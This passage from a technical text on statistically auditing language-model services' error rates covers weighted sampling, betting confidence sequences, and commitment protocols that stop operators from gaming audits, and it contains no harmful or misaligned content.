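for $\alpha = 0.05$. With $\pi_{\min} = 1/30$ and 100,000 responses, the limit is 0.09%. Uniform 5% sampling gives 0.06%, so the risk-based plan is 1.5 times worse with the same number of checks. It does no better than checking everything at 3.3%, which would take only about 3,300 checks. The additional checks of risky responses contribute nothing.

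No better method can avoid this. If the service makes errors at rate $m$ and all of them fall among the ordinary responses, the auditor finds none with probability $(1-m/30)^t$. A valid bound can exclude $m$ on a clean record only if this probability is at most 5%, which is the same condition as above. She could do better only by assuming that ordinary responses are no worse than risky ones, which the audit is partly meant to test.

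The amount this bettor loses from an error depends on the error's class. An error in the risky class has $Z_t = 5$ and takes about a sixth of her wealth, while one in the ordinary class has $Z_t = 30$ and takes all of it.

### Off-policy confidence sequences

The method comes from research on recommendation systems. A website records what it showed each visitor and how the visitor reacted, and its engineers want to know how a different rule for choosing what to show would have done. This problem is called off-policy evaluation. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) gave the first betting solution. Their method weights each reaction by $w$, the probability of the recorded choice under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. For an audit, the reaction is the error indicator and the new rule is "verify every response", so $w_t = A_t/\pi_t$.

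Their bettor plays two games at once, using the fact that $w$ has mean 1 and that the weighted outcome has the mean in question. For an upper limit she bets on correct responses, weighted in the same way. In the notation used here, her wealth is multiplied in each round by

$$1+\lambda_1(w_t-1)+\lambda_2\bigl(w_t(1-E_t)-(1-m)\bigr).$$

The second game alone would be too noisy to be useful for rare errors, because its outcome depends mostly on how many checks the coin tosses produce. In the example, its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times that of $Z_t$. The first game cancels this noise when $\lambda_1 = -\lambda_2$, because the multiplier then reduces to $1-\lambda_2(Z_t-m)$, the bet on errors alone. Their fast algorithm never risks more than half of the bettor's wealth in one round, which limits $\lambda_2$ to $\pi_{\min}/2$ in this case.

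Karampatziakis and colleagues assumed independent data and a fixed rule for the recorded choices. An auditor who raises her verification probabilities after finding errors breaks the second assumption. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes both assumptions. It allows the probabilities to depend on the whole history and adds an empirical-Bernstein bound on the running average for outcomes whose mean changes.

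They also do not need $\pi_{\min}$, because their bounds require only a lower limit on the weighted outcome, which is always at least zero. They give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Nearly all weights are then 5, so a bound that scales with the largest possible weight, 1,000, would be needlessly wide.

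This freedom is less useful to an auditor of rare errors. To get an upper limit without knowing $\pi_{\min}$, she again has to weight the correct responses, which brings back the sixteenfold standard error. Waudby-Smith and colleagues try to remedy this by forecasting each outcome, subtracting the forecast before weighting and adding it back afterwards. If the forecast is always "no error", their weighted quantity becomes $1-Z_t$, which can fall as low as $1-1/\pi_{\min}$, so the stake must again be capped near $\pi_{\min}$. They let the user limit how much of the forecast to subtract. In their simulations with easily predicted outcomes, bounds that used more of the forecast were wider at the start but narrower in the long run.

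For errors, a better forecast helps much only if it identifies individual wrong responses. In the example, forecasting an 8% chance of error for every risky response and 0.22% for every ordinary one lowers the variance by only about 3%.

Verification can also change the error rate it measures. If the operator repairs the model whenever a check finds an error, later error rates depend on which responses the auditor chose to check. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that their intervals remain valid in such cases, but for the mean conditional on what actually happened. An auditor can therefore report how often the audited service failed, but should not claim that it would have failed as often without the audit.

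*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the same weights to research on the inner workings of neural networks. Its experiments alter a network internally and test whether a simplified version still gives the same answer. The aim is to estimate an average over a declared distribution of alterations while concentrating on those likely to cause failures. Asiaee draws alterations from a mixture, with share $a$ from a failure-seeking distribution and share $1-a$ from the declared one, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-a)$. He proves that the weighted average stays unbiased even if the failure-seeking distribution is adapted to earlier results. He also gives a Hoeffding confidence sequence whose width includes the factor $1/(1-a)$, and a betting confidence sequence on the weighted scores divided by the largest weight. Dividing by the largest weight is equivalent to the stake cap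 above.

The measured costs are sobering. For one compressed image classifier that agreed with the original 99% of the time, certifying 90% agreement took 1,141 draws with Hoeffding and 64 with betting, both without adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling with $a = 0.3$ raised the betting figure to 131. Asiaee then compared three samplers over five runs each:

| Median draws needed | Declared distribution | Fixed failure-seeking part | Learning failure-seeking part |
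|---|---|---|---|
| Certify at least 90% agreement (true value about 92%) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |
| Show that agreement is below 70% (true value about 55%) | 88 | 201 | 118 |

The adaptive samplers had the higher median in both tasks, although the one that learns beat the declared distribution in three of the second task's five matched runs. Five runs are few, but the pattern fits the theory. Weighting removes the bias whatever the sampler does, but it narrows the interval only if the sampler gives more probability to the items that contain errors. An auditor whose risk score is uninformative would do better with uniform checks.

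### Faults in the record and how they show

These results require that the recorded $\pi_t$ is the true probability and that every selected response gets a verdict. The auditor can test this with the total weight $\sum A_i/\pi_i$, which should stay close to the number of responses served because each term has mean 1. In the example, the total should be 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,600. To monitor it continually, the auditor can play Karampatziakis and colleagues' first game on its own, with wealth $\prod(1+\lambda_i(w_i-1))$, and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen threshold. If the probabilities are right, a threshold of 100 gives a false alarm in at most 1% of audits.

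The table shows typical faults in the example, where the true rate is 1.0%.

| Fault | Estimate | Total weight | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes half of the errors found | 0.5% | 99,500 | selected responses without a verdict |
| Ordinary responses have $\pi_t = 0$ | 0.8% | 10,000 | total weight |
| The system checks risky responses at 10% but records 20% | 0.6% | 95,000 | 1,000 checks in the risky class instead of 2,000 |
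| Checks of a quarter of the wrong responses time out and count as correct | 0.75% | 100,000 | record of timeouts |
| Verdicts for the last tenth of the traffic are outstanding and count as correct | 0.9% | 100,000 | record of open checks |

The first fault makes a check's chance of being recorded depend on its outcome. This barely changes the total weight, because errors are a small part of the checks. To catch it, the auditor has to store each coin toss before anyone sees the verdict and later require a verdict for every selected response.

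The opposite case is more common. Suppose the operator also checks every response that draws a complaint, and half of all errors do. If the logged probabilities for these responses are still 20% and 3.3%, the estimate rises to about 5.5%. The operator can use complaints to choose checks, since $\pi_t$ may depend on anything visible, but the auditor must record the true probability, which is 1 for a response with a complaint. She must then wait until the complaint period closes before computing $Z_t$.

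If a response has zero probability of being checked, no weight can make up for its absence from the sample. This happens whenever a fixed rule picks the checks, for example "verify the ten highest risk scores each hour". Hajihashemi and Shen's system avoids the problem by checking a random share of confident responses. Sometimes zeros are unavoidable, as when some customers forbid anyone to read their conversations. If those conversations make up 1% of the traffic, the auditor can bound the error rate in the rest and add one percentage point to the upper bound, which allows for every unread response being wrong.

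Wrong probabilities usually arise when the log doesn't match what the sampler actually did. For example, a rate limit may cancel some of the selected checks while the log keeps the intended probability. Comparing the number of checks in each class with its expected value reveals such mismatches much sooner than looking at the total weight. In the third row of the table, the total weight is about three standard deviations too low, but the count in the risky class is 25 standard deviations too low.

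Some selection rules have no simple formula for $\pi_t$, so the auditor has to estimate it, perhaps by running the rule many times on the same response. The upper limit must then allow for error in the estimate. If $\pi_t$ now denotes the estimate, and the true probability is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_t$ for every response, the mean of $Z_t$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)p_t$, so dividing the upper limit by $1-\varepsilon$ keeps it valid. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the empirical-Bernstein limit in the example rises from 1.67% to 1.85%.

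A check that times out has no verdict, and dropping it could bias the estimated error rate downward, because long or strange responses may be both slower to verify and more often wrong. For an upper limit, the auditor should count every timeout as an error. But if 2% of the checks in each class time out, this raises the estimate by about two percentage points, twice the error rate itself. A less conservative solution is to retry a random half of the timeouts with no time limit and record $\pi_t/2$ as the verification probability for the retried responses. The weights then account for the other half.

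Late results can invalidate the bound when lateness depends on the verdict. Suppose the 100,000 requests arrive over a month, and reviewers settle correct responses within a day but take a week to confirm an error. A bettor at the largest stake who enters 0 for every open check would exclude the true rate of 1% after about 9,000 responses, on the third day. The auditor can safely either compute the bound only up to the oldest open check or provisionally count open checks as errors. In either case, she should process the responses in the order the service answered them and set each stake or guess using only the results of earlier responses.

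### Why the server must commit before the draw

The proof of unbiasedness treats $E_t$ as already fixed when the auditor randomly decides whether to check request $t$. A server can break this condition if it learns which requests will be checked before it responds, by running the advertised model for the selected 5% and a cheaper one for the rest. Every check then passes and every $Z_t$ is 0. The auditor's upper limit falls as fast as it would for a perfect service, to 0.06% after 100,000 requests under uniform sampling, although 95% of the responses came from the wrong model.

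The draw must therefore come after the response. If the auditor takes the responses from the operator's own log, the server must also commit to its output before the draw, by publishing something that fixes the output without revealing it. Otherwise, the operator could replace the selected entries before handing them over. In *IMMACULATE*, for example, the auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary users, and the server commits to its logits during inference, before it knows which responses it will have to prove.

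Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol for data that the owner wants to keep private. Applied to a log of responses, it runs as follows:

1. The operator computes a hash of every response, a short fingerprint that would change if the response changed. It mixes in a secret random number each time, so that nobody can guess the text from the fingerprint.
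2. It signs the list of fingerprints, states the verification probability, and registers the list with several independent servers, which record the time.
3. A public network, the randomness beacon, publishes a new random number every three seconds. The protocol uses the number from a round that was still in the future when the operator registered the list.
4. Anyone can combine this number with each fingerprint to get a pseudorandom value. The protocol selects a response if its value falls below a threshold set by the verification probability.
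5. The operator reveals the selected responses, and the auditor compares them with their fingerprints. A response that the operator fails to reveal counts as a failed check.

Step 4 selects each response independently with a known probability, as $Z_t$ requires. (The protocol can also draw a fixed number of responses, which suits the methods for sampling from a closed batch.) Each list has a single probability, so an auditor who wants to select risky responses with probability 20% and the rest with probability 3.3% needs two lists. She has to state these probabilities before the draw, so she can adapt them only between registrations.

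An operator could still cheat by registering several versions of the list, waiting for the random number, and showing the auditor only the version with the most favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the advantage for 1,000 items, ten of them bad, with 10% selected. A single draw misses all the bad items with probability 35%, while an operator who can choose among five draws has an 88% chance of finding one that does. Their protocol therefore has the auditor and operator agree on a name for the audit beforehand. The servers accept only one list under that name, and the auditor queries them directly to check which list they hold, so the operator cannot abandon an unfavourable draw and blame a technical failure.

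Without an outside source of randomness, this attack takes very little compute. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) studies a server that splits a model's computation into pieces, commits to the values passed between them, and proves a few pieces chosen at random. When the sample depended only on the server's own commitment, the server could insert a false value, check the resulting sample, and change the commitment until the sample missed the false pieces. With GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

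Lim and Yong also warn that their system can prove twelve requests together but draws one sample for all of them, so the requests don't count as twelve independent audits. The same problem arises for $Z_t$ if a single coin toss decides whether the auditor verifies a whole batch. The outcome is already known when she reaches the second response, so the martingale argument fails. She should treat the batch as one observation.

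A commitment covers only the responses on the list. If an operator leaves bad responses off the list, their verification probability is zero. The auditor cannot detect this from the total weight if she also takes the number of responses from the list, so she needs an independent count, such as the number of requests on the customers' bills.

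## Choosing which responses to verify

The verification probabilities in the last example, 20% for risky responses and 1/30 for ordinary ones, halved the variance of $Z_t$ without extra checks. They follow from a general rule and give the smallest variance of any pair for the same number of checks.

### The square-root rule

Let $r$ be the expected error rate among responses that look alike to the auditor, such as those in one risk class, and let $\pi$ be the probability with which she verifies them. $Z_t$ equals $1/\pi$ if the response is an error and she verifies it, which happens with probability $r\pi$. Otherwise it is 0. The mean of $Z_t^2$ is therefore

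$$r\pi \cdot \frac{1}{\pi^2} = \frac{r}{\pi}.$$

If the mix of traffic and the error rates stay the same, the variance of $Z_t$ is $E[r/\pi]-p^2$, where $E$ averages over the traffic. Only the first term depends on the plan. The auditor wants to make it as small as possible while keeping the average probability $E[\pi]$ at her budget $b$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left(E\left[\sqrt{r}\right]\right)^2 = \left(E\left[\sqrt{\frac{r}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi}\right]\right)^2 \leq E\left[\frac{r}{\pi}\right]\cdot b.$$

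The two sides are equal exactly when $\sqrt{r/\pi}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi}$, so the best plan is

$$\pi = \frac{b\sqrt{r}}{E[\sqrt{r}]}.$$

In the example, $\sqrt{r}$ is 0.283 for risky responses and 0.047 for ordinary ones, with an average of 0.0705. With a budget of 5%, the verification probabilities are therefore 20% for risky responses and 3.3% for ordinary ones.

It is tempting to go further and verify responses in proportion to their error rate. This finds many more errors, but the whole gain in precision disappears:

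| Plan | Risky | Ordinary | Errors found in 100,000 responses | Variance of $Z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 50 | 0.20 |
| $\pi$ proportional to $\sqrt{r}$ | 20% | 3.3% | 167 | 0.10 |
| $\pi$ proportional to $r$ | 40% | 1.1% | 323 | 0.20 |

In the last plan, $r/\pi$ equals $p/b$ in every class, which is also its average under uniform sampling. The auditor finds only about two errors among the ordinary responses, and each counts as 91.

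The gain depends on how well the risk score separates responses that are likely to contain errors from the rest. If the tenth of traffic scored as risky had an error rate of 2% and the rest 0.89%, the square-root rule would lower the variance by only 2%. If the score picked out 2% of the traffic that contained 80% of the errors, the rule would lower the variance by about two thirds.

The auditor has to estimate $r$, but a wrong estimate raises the variance only slightly because the rule uses the square root of $r$. If she thinks ordinary responses fail twice as often as they do, the variance rises by about 3%. The same derivation covers checks that differ in cost and errors that differ in importance. If a check costs $c$ and an error has weight $w$, such as the refund due, $\pi$ should be proportional to $w\sqrt{r/c}$. Where the formula gives more than 1, she verifies every response of that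 kind and spreads the remaining budget over the others by the same rule.

### A floor under the probability

Suppose a new classifier splits the ordinary traffic in half and predicts an error rate of 0.43% for one half and 0.01% for the other. The square-root rule then verifies the supposedly safest responses with a probability of 0.8%. The table compares this plan with one that never lets the verification probability fall below 2.5%. All three plans in the table use the same number of checks on average.

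| Plan | Variance if the predictions are right | Variance if the "safest" half fails at 0.5% | Upper limit if 100,000 responses yield no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 5% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06% |
| Square-root rule | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.37% |
| Square-root rule, floor of 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12% |

The floor raises the variance only slightly if the classifier is right, and halves it if the classifier is wrong. In general, if $\pi$ never falls below a share $\beta$ of the budget $b$, then $E[r/\pi]$ is at most $p/(\beta b)$. The variance is then at most about $1/\beta$ times that of uniform sampling, however bad the risk score. For example, a floor at half the uniform rate can at worst double the variance.

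A floor is also necessary if the auditor learns $r$ from her own checks. A class in which she has found no errors gets an estimate of 0. Without a floor she would stop checking it, and would never discover that the estimate was wrong.

The floor also matters because the smallest verification probability limits the stakes in the betting bound. The plan with the smallest variance therefore doesn't always give the narrowest bound. With only the original two classes, the auditor could verify risky responses at 14% and ordinary ones at 4%. This raises the variance by 7% compared with the square-root rule, but changes the betting margin after 100,000 responses by less than 0.01 percentage points. This plan is better because its higher floor gives more protection against a bad risk score.

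### Starting from a prediction

A cheap predictor can also improve the estimate itself. Let $g_t$ be the predicted probability that response $t$ is an error. (The guess in the empirical-Bernstein bound only affected the margin, and the auditor had to make it before seeing the response. The prediction here may use the response.) If she doesn't verify the response, she records $g_t$. If she does, she records $g_t+(E_t-g_t)/\pi_t$. Both cases fit into one formula:

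$$\tilde Z_t = g_t+\frac{A_t(E_t-g_t)}{\pi_t}.$$

This is unbiased for the same reason as $Z_t$. With everything except the coin toss fixed,

$$E[\tilde Z_t \mid \text{past, response } t, E_t] = g_t+\pi_t\cdot\frac{E_t-g_t}{\pi_t} = E_t.$$

The prediction $g_t$ cancels in expectation, so even a poor prediction does not bias the estimate, provided the auditor fixes it before the random draw that decides whether to verify the response. With $g_t = 0$, the formula gives the ordinary Horvitz–Thompson value.

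A bad prediction can still widen the bound. For a given response, the toss adds a variance of $(E_t-g_t)^2(1/\pi_t-1)$. Averaged over responses with error rate $r$ and prediction $g$, this becomes

$$\left[r(1-r)+(g-r)^2\right]\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right).$$

Without a predictor, the term in square brackets would be $r$, so the predictor helps exactly when $0 < g < 2r$. The best prediction is $g = r$, which removes a share $r$ of the variance due to the toss. That share is only 1% for a class with an error rate of 1%, so the predictor has to single out individual wrong responses to help much.

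Suppose 1% of all responses are errors, and a verifier that uses little compute flags 0.6% of responses. If 80% of the flagged responses are errors, they account for about half of all errors. The auditor predicts an error probability of 0.8 for flagged responses and 0 for the rest.

| Variance per response | Uniform 5% | Best probabilities for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prediction | 0.20 | 0.12 |
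| With the prediction | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Either method alone achieves most of the gain, because both use the same information. With a prediction, the best $\pi$ is proportional to the square root of the term in square brackets, which is $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ if $g = r$. The probability of verifying a flagged response then drops from 58% to 27%, because the auditor learns less from a verdict she can already guess.

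Suppose the verifier flags 5% of the traffic and only 10% of the flagged responses are errors. Under uniform sampling, treating each flag as a certain error ($g = 1$) raises the variance from 0.20 to 0.96. Predicting a 10% chance of error for each flagged response instead lowers the variance slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19. Treating flags as certain reduces the variance only if more than half of the flagged responses are errors.

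To protect herself, she can multiply the prediction by a weight learned from earlier checks. Under uniform sampling, the best weight is the average of $g_tE_t$ divided by the average of $g_t^2$. For the bad verifier this weight is 0.1, which turns each flag into the correct 10% prediction.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, use a similar safeguard. They audit a finite set of transactions to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated, using scores from an AI system of unknown accuracy. After each draw, they compare the transaction's score with the average score they expected to draw, and they add a multiple of the difference, learned from earlier draws, to the estimate. In simulations with 200 transactions, the correction made many checks unnecessary when the scores were 90% truth and 10%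 noise. As the share of noise grew, the multiple shrank and the correction eliminated fewer checks.

The upper limits from betting and the empirical-Bernstein bound still hold for $\tilde Z_t$, because they need only a ceiling on the values, and $\tilde Z_t$ never exceeds $1/\pi_{\min}$. Lower limits get worse, because $\tilde Z_t$ can fall far below zero. If the auditor predicts 0.8 for a response, verifies it with probability 5% and finds it correct, she records $-15.2$. To keep her wealth from going negative after such a result, a bettor who wants to show that the error rate is above 1% can stake at most about 0.07, compared with 100 when there is no prediction.

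*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the corrected value to a stream of fresh cases to find the best of several service configurations. A language model scores every case, and people audit some of them, with a probability that may depend on the score. The paper gives typical costs of 1 cent for a model score and 20 cents for a human review. To compare two configurations, it derives a square-root rule with a floor that replaces $r$ with the expected squared difference between the two configurations' prediction errors.

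The paper also shows that a crude bound can undo much of the benefit of a careful sampling plan. Its confidence sequence for the average correction ignores the actual variance, as Hoeffding's bound on $Z_t$ does. With a floor of 1/30 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin after 100,000 cases is about 54 percentage points. In one simulation with four configurations, all 1,000 runs kept their coverage, but none had reached a decision after 2,000 rounds.

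### Sampling from a finite set

An auditor of live traffic sees each response once and decides whether to verify it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, contrast this with a benchmark, where the evaluator can pick any question at any time. An auditor who works from last month's log can also pick any response at any time.

This changes the formulas. In a stream, each response has its own verification probability, and these probabilities average to the budget. In a finite set of $N$ responses, the auditor draws one at a time, and the probabilities $q_i$ of drawing each unchecked response add up to 1. If she draws response $i$, she records

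$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{checked}}E_j+\sum_{\text{unchecked}}g_j\right)+\frac{E_i-g_i}{Nq_i},$$

where "checked" refers to the draws before this one. The last term has mean $\sum_{\text{unchecked}}(E_j-g_j)/N$, which replaces all the predictions with the true results. The mean of the whole expression is therefore the realised error rate of the set. In a stream, the auditor records a value for every response, including those she skips. Here she records one only when she makes a check.

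*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate a language model's error rate on a fixed pool of test questions. A smaller model with 7 or 8 billion parameters supplies the predictions. The method draws questions with large expected prediction errors more often, but each question's chance of being drawn is always at least 40% of what it would be under uniform sampling. The table gives the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide.

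| Question pool | Size | Standard betting, uniform sampling | New construction, uniform sampling, no predictor | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54% to 62%, but more than half of that saving comes from the new interval construction. The predictor and the choice of questions together save another 18% to 37%. Choosing the questions lowered the variance by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and only 5% on AG News.

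These intervals also cover the error rate on new questions of the same kind, so they need an extra margin because the pool is only a sample of such questions. Zhou and colleagues compute this margin with Hoeffding's inequality, using half of the allowed failure probability. For SST-2 it adds 0.57 points on each side, and checking more responses from the same pool cannot reduce it. That is acceptable for an interval 5 points wide but would be large relative to a 1% error rate.

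Cer-Eval uses the same labels to divide the questions into groups and to compute the interval. In simulations, its interval missed the true rate in 16.1% of runs, although the target was 5%. An auditor can redraw her risk classes after each verdict, provided she uses the new classes only for later draws and predictions.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, estimate the share of wrong labels in finite datasets. Their main case consists of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners' payments can depend on the species recorded. The method groups the records by their submitted label, predicts the error rate $e$ in each group, and draws records with probability proportional to $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. This is the square-root rule for an auditor who uses predictions. It makes 30% of the draws uniformly. The table shows the median number of expert reviews needed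 to reach a margin of 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. (The first column is a rough calculation from the sample size that the paper gives for an ordinary single-look interval.)

| Dataset | Share of wrong labels | Uniform sampling | Square-root rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya wildlife | 18% | 814 | 603 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 17% | 980 | 790 | 19% |
| ReImageNet (images) | 8% | 1,539 | 1,394 | 9% |
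| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 1% | 293 | 281 | 4% |

Both methods use the same predictions, so the difference comes only from which records they choose. The difference is smallest on CleanCoNLL, the dataset most like a service with rare errors. However, a margin of 2 points is twice the error rate on that dataset, so the comparison is of little use for audits that need a precise limit.

On the Kenyan data, Lin and colleagues also tried drawing records in proportion to their predicted probability of being mislabelled, but the median run had not reached the target after 5,000 reviews. This rule comes from the financial audits of Shekhar and colleagues, where it is optimal under different conditions. If transaction $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the reported money and a fraction $f_i$ of it is misstated, the auditor records $w_if_i/q_i$ when she draws it. If $q_i$ is proportional to $w_if_i$,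 every draw gives the same value, so the variance is zero. But this requires scores that closely track each transaction's actual misstatement. Among records with a mislabel probability of 10%, only about one in ten is wrong, and the wrong ones then have values far above the average.

Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend using scores to choose which transactions to draw only if the scores' relative error has a known maximum. Without one, the bettor has to allow for a badly misstated transaction with a tiny score, and so can stake very little. Their alternative is to draw in proportion to reported value, which needs no scores. In simulations with a target width of 5 percentage points, this did better than uniform sampling in all four set-ups. They also used the fact that every unchecked transaction is between 0% and 100% misstated, which gives limits that hold with certainty. Without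 those limits, uniform sampling checked every transaction.

The restriction on stakes can make uniform sampling the better choice even when the predictions are perfect. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* predicts a new model's answers to a finite set of questions from the records of earlier models. In a simulation with 500 questions and known probabilities of a correct answer, the betting method needed far more questions with its adaptive rule than with uniform sampling. If one question's chance of being selected is a tenth of what it would be under uniform sampling, the largest stake against an accuracy of 80% falls from 0.56 to 0.09. A second construction, based on likelihood ratios, was less affected by small selection probabilities but more affected by wrong predictions. No selection rule was best in all of five other simulated settings, but betting with uniform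 sampling was competitive in each.

The largest reduction in labels in these studies comes from a comparison of models. Ao and colleagues had two models, each with two prompts, classify 385 requests from bank customers. One human label per request is enough to grade all four answers. Finding a model and prompt within one percentage point of the best pair took 222 labels on average with uniform sampling, and 28 when they sampled only the requests on which the answers differed. When they also adapted the draws, the average fell to 24. All four answers agreed on the other 338 requests, so labeling those could not change the ranking. An auditor who wants the error rate itself cannot skip such requests, because four identical answers can all be wrong.

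## Certifying that the error rate is below a limit

A contract or release policy usually requires the error rate to be below a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, such as 1%. Assume for now that the error rate $p$ is constant and that the auditor checks every response with the same probability. She could compute a full confidence sequence and wait for its upper end to fall below $\varepsilon$, but it is simpler to make a single bet against the claim that the rate is at least $\varepsilon$.

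### Certificates and alarms

The auditor starts with wealth 1 and uses only negative stakes $\lambda$, so she gains from correct responses. If $p \geq \varepsilon$, her expected multiplier in each round is $1+\lambda(p-\varepsilon) \leq 1$, so her wealth is a supermartingale. She certifies that $p < \varepsilon$ when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most $\alpha$ if $p \geq \varepsilon$.

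If $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $\alpha = 5\%$ and she expects an error rate of about 0.5%, her best stake is $-0.505$. Each correct response then multiplies her wealth by 1.005, and each error halves it. With no errors, her wealth reaches 20 after 595 checks and she can certify. With $k$ errors, she needs about $595+139k$ checks. If the service's error rate is exactly 1% and the audit never ends, the chance of a false certificate is very close to 5%, because her wealth grows in steps of only half a percent and so barely overshoots 20.

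She also runs the opposite test, using positive stakes to bet against the claim that the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and raises an alarm when this second account reaches $1/\alpha$. With a stake suited to a true rate of 2%, each error doubles her wealth and each correct response reduces it by 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the alarm takes about 770 checks, or about 15,000 requests at 5% sampling. If the true rate is 5% and the stake suits it, the alarm takes about 73 checks.

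The two tests don't have to split $\alpha$ between them, because only one can be wrong unless the rate equals the limit exactly. A certificate can be false only if the rate is at or above the limit, and an alarm can be false only if the rate is at or below the limit. If the rate is very close to the limit, the tests may run for a very long time without producing either a certificate or an alarm.

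### How many checks to expect

With the best stake, the average growth of log-wealth per check is

$$D(p\,\|\,\varepsilon) = p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true rate and the limit. It is zero when they are equal and increases as they move apart. Log-wealth starts at 0 and has to reach $\log(1/\alpha)$. If $\tau$ is the number of checks at that point, an identity due to Wald says that the expected log-wealth at $\tau$ equals the growth per check times the expected number of checks. Ignoring the small overshoot,

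$$E[\tau] \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D(p\,\|\,\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$ this gives the second column of the table. The last column is for an auditor who doesn't know the rate and spreads her money evenly over all rates below 1%. It assumes that the observed error rate stays equal to the true one.

| True error rate | Checks with the best stake | Requests at 5% sampling | Checks with the mixture |
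|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 6,000 | 450 |
| 0.5% | 1,900 | 39,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.8% | 13,800 | 276,000 | 22,600 |
| 0.9% | 57,000 | 1.15 million | 108,000 |

When $p$ is near the limit $\varepsilon$, $D$ is approximately $(\varepsilon-p)^2/(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$, so halving the gap between them quadruples the number of checks. An operator can therefore certify sooner by keeping the error rate well below the limit or negotiating a looser limit. Making the certificate more reliable by reducing $\alpha$ from 5% to 1% takes only 54% more checks.

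These are averages, and individual audits vary widely. At a true rate of 0.5%, about half of audits finish within 1,500 checks, but one in ten needs more than about 3,500.

The mixture needs more samples than a stake chosen for the true error rate, but it protects an auditor who guesses that rate wrongly. If she fixes her stake for a rate of 0.5% and the true rate is above 0.72%, she loses money on average and may never certify a service that meets the limit.

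Checking risky responses more often can also reduce the number of requests needed. The plan that halved the variance of $Z_t$ earlier would roughly halve the 1.15 million requests in the last row. But for a service that makes no errors, it would raise the requirement from 6,000 requests to about 9,000, because the smallest verification probability limits the stake.

No valid test can do much better than the best stake. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, prove a lower bound for every sequential test that certifies a bad service with probability at most $\alpha$ and a good one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Such a test needs on average at least

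$$\frac{D(1-\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)}{D(p\,\|\,\varepsilon)}$$

checks of the good service. The denominator is the average evidence that one check provides. The numerator is the least evidence that can make the same verdict 95% likely for one service and only 5% likely for the other. For $\alpha = 5\%$ it is 2.65, slightly less than $\log 20 \approx 3.00$, so at a true rate of 0.5% the minimum is about 1,700 checks.

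### Several models, traffic classes or limits

If an auditor tests 20 separate services at the 5% level, and each service's error rate is exactly at the limit, she has a 64% chance of issuing at least one false certificate. To keep that chance at most $\alpha$, she can divide $\alpha$ among the tests. If she divides it equally among $J$ tests, each test has to reach a wealth of $J/\alpha$.

This division adds relatively few checks per test because the number of checks depends only on the logarithm of the threshold. With ten tests, each takes 77% more checks than a single test would. The amount of traffic required is usually the greater problem. If ten equally large traffic classes each have an error rate of 0.5% and each needs its own certificate, the auditor needs about 3,400 checks per class, which takes about 690,000 requests in total. One certificate covering all the traffic takes about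 39,000.

The shares need not be equal, but she must fix them before seeing the results. She might give half of $\alpha$ to the class where errors do the most harm. For an open-ended series of model versions, version $j$ can get $6\alpha/(\pi^2j^2)$, where $\pi$ is again the circle constant. A vendor who fails an audit and applies again with the same model should also use the next share, since otherwise a vendor who kept applying would eventually get a certificate.

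She can test several limits on the same error rate, such as 2%, then 1.5%, then 1%, without dividing $\alpha$ among them. If her wealth never falls as the limit rises, as with the mixture above, any false certificate implies that her wealth against the true rate has also reached $1/\alpha$. That happens with probability at most $\alpha$, however many limits she tests.

She can also test several groups in a fixed order, which avoids dividing $\alpha$ among them. Each test uses the full $\alpha$, but she certifies a group only after certifying all the groups before it. A false certificate is then possible only if she wrongly certifies the first group in the order whose error rate is above its limit, so the chance of any false certificate is again at most $\alpha$. However, a slow test delays certification of every group after it.

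### Choosing which answers to release

Conformal Selective Acting uses certificates to decide which answers a service may release. The method is for organizations, such as hospitals or law firms, that run a specialized model and keep retraining it. Each answer gets a score, where a lower score means more confidence. The service releases only answers that score at or below a threshold. A higher threshold releases more answers but usually more errors too. The method tests a grid of thresholds in parallel and uses the highest one certified so far, releasing nothing until it has certified one.

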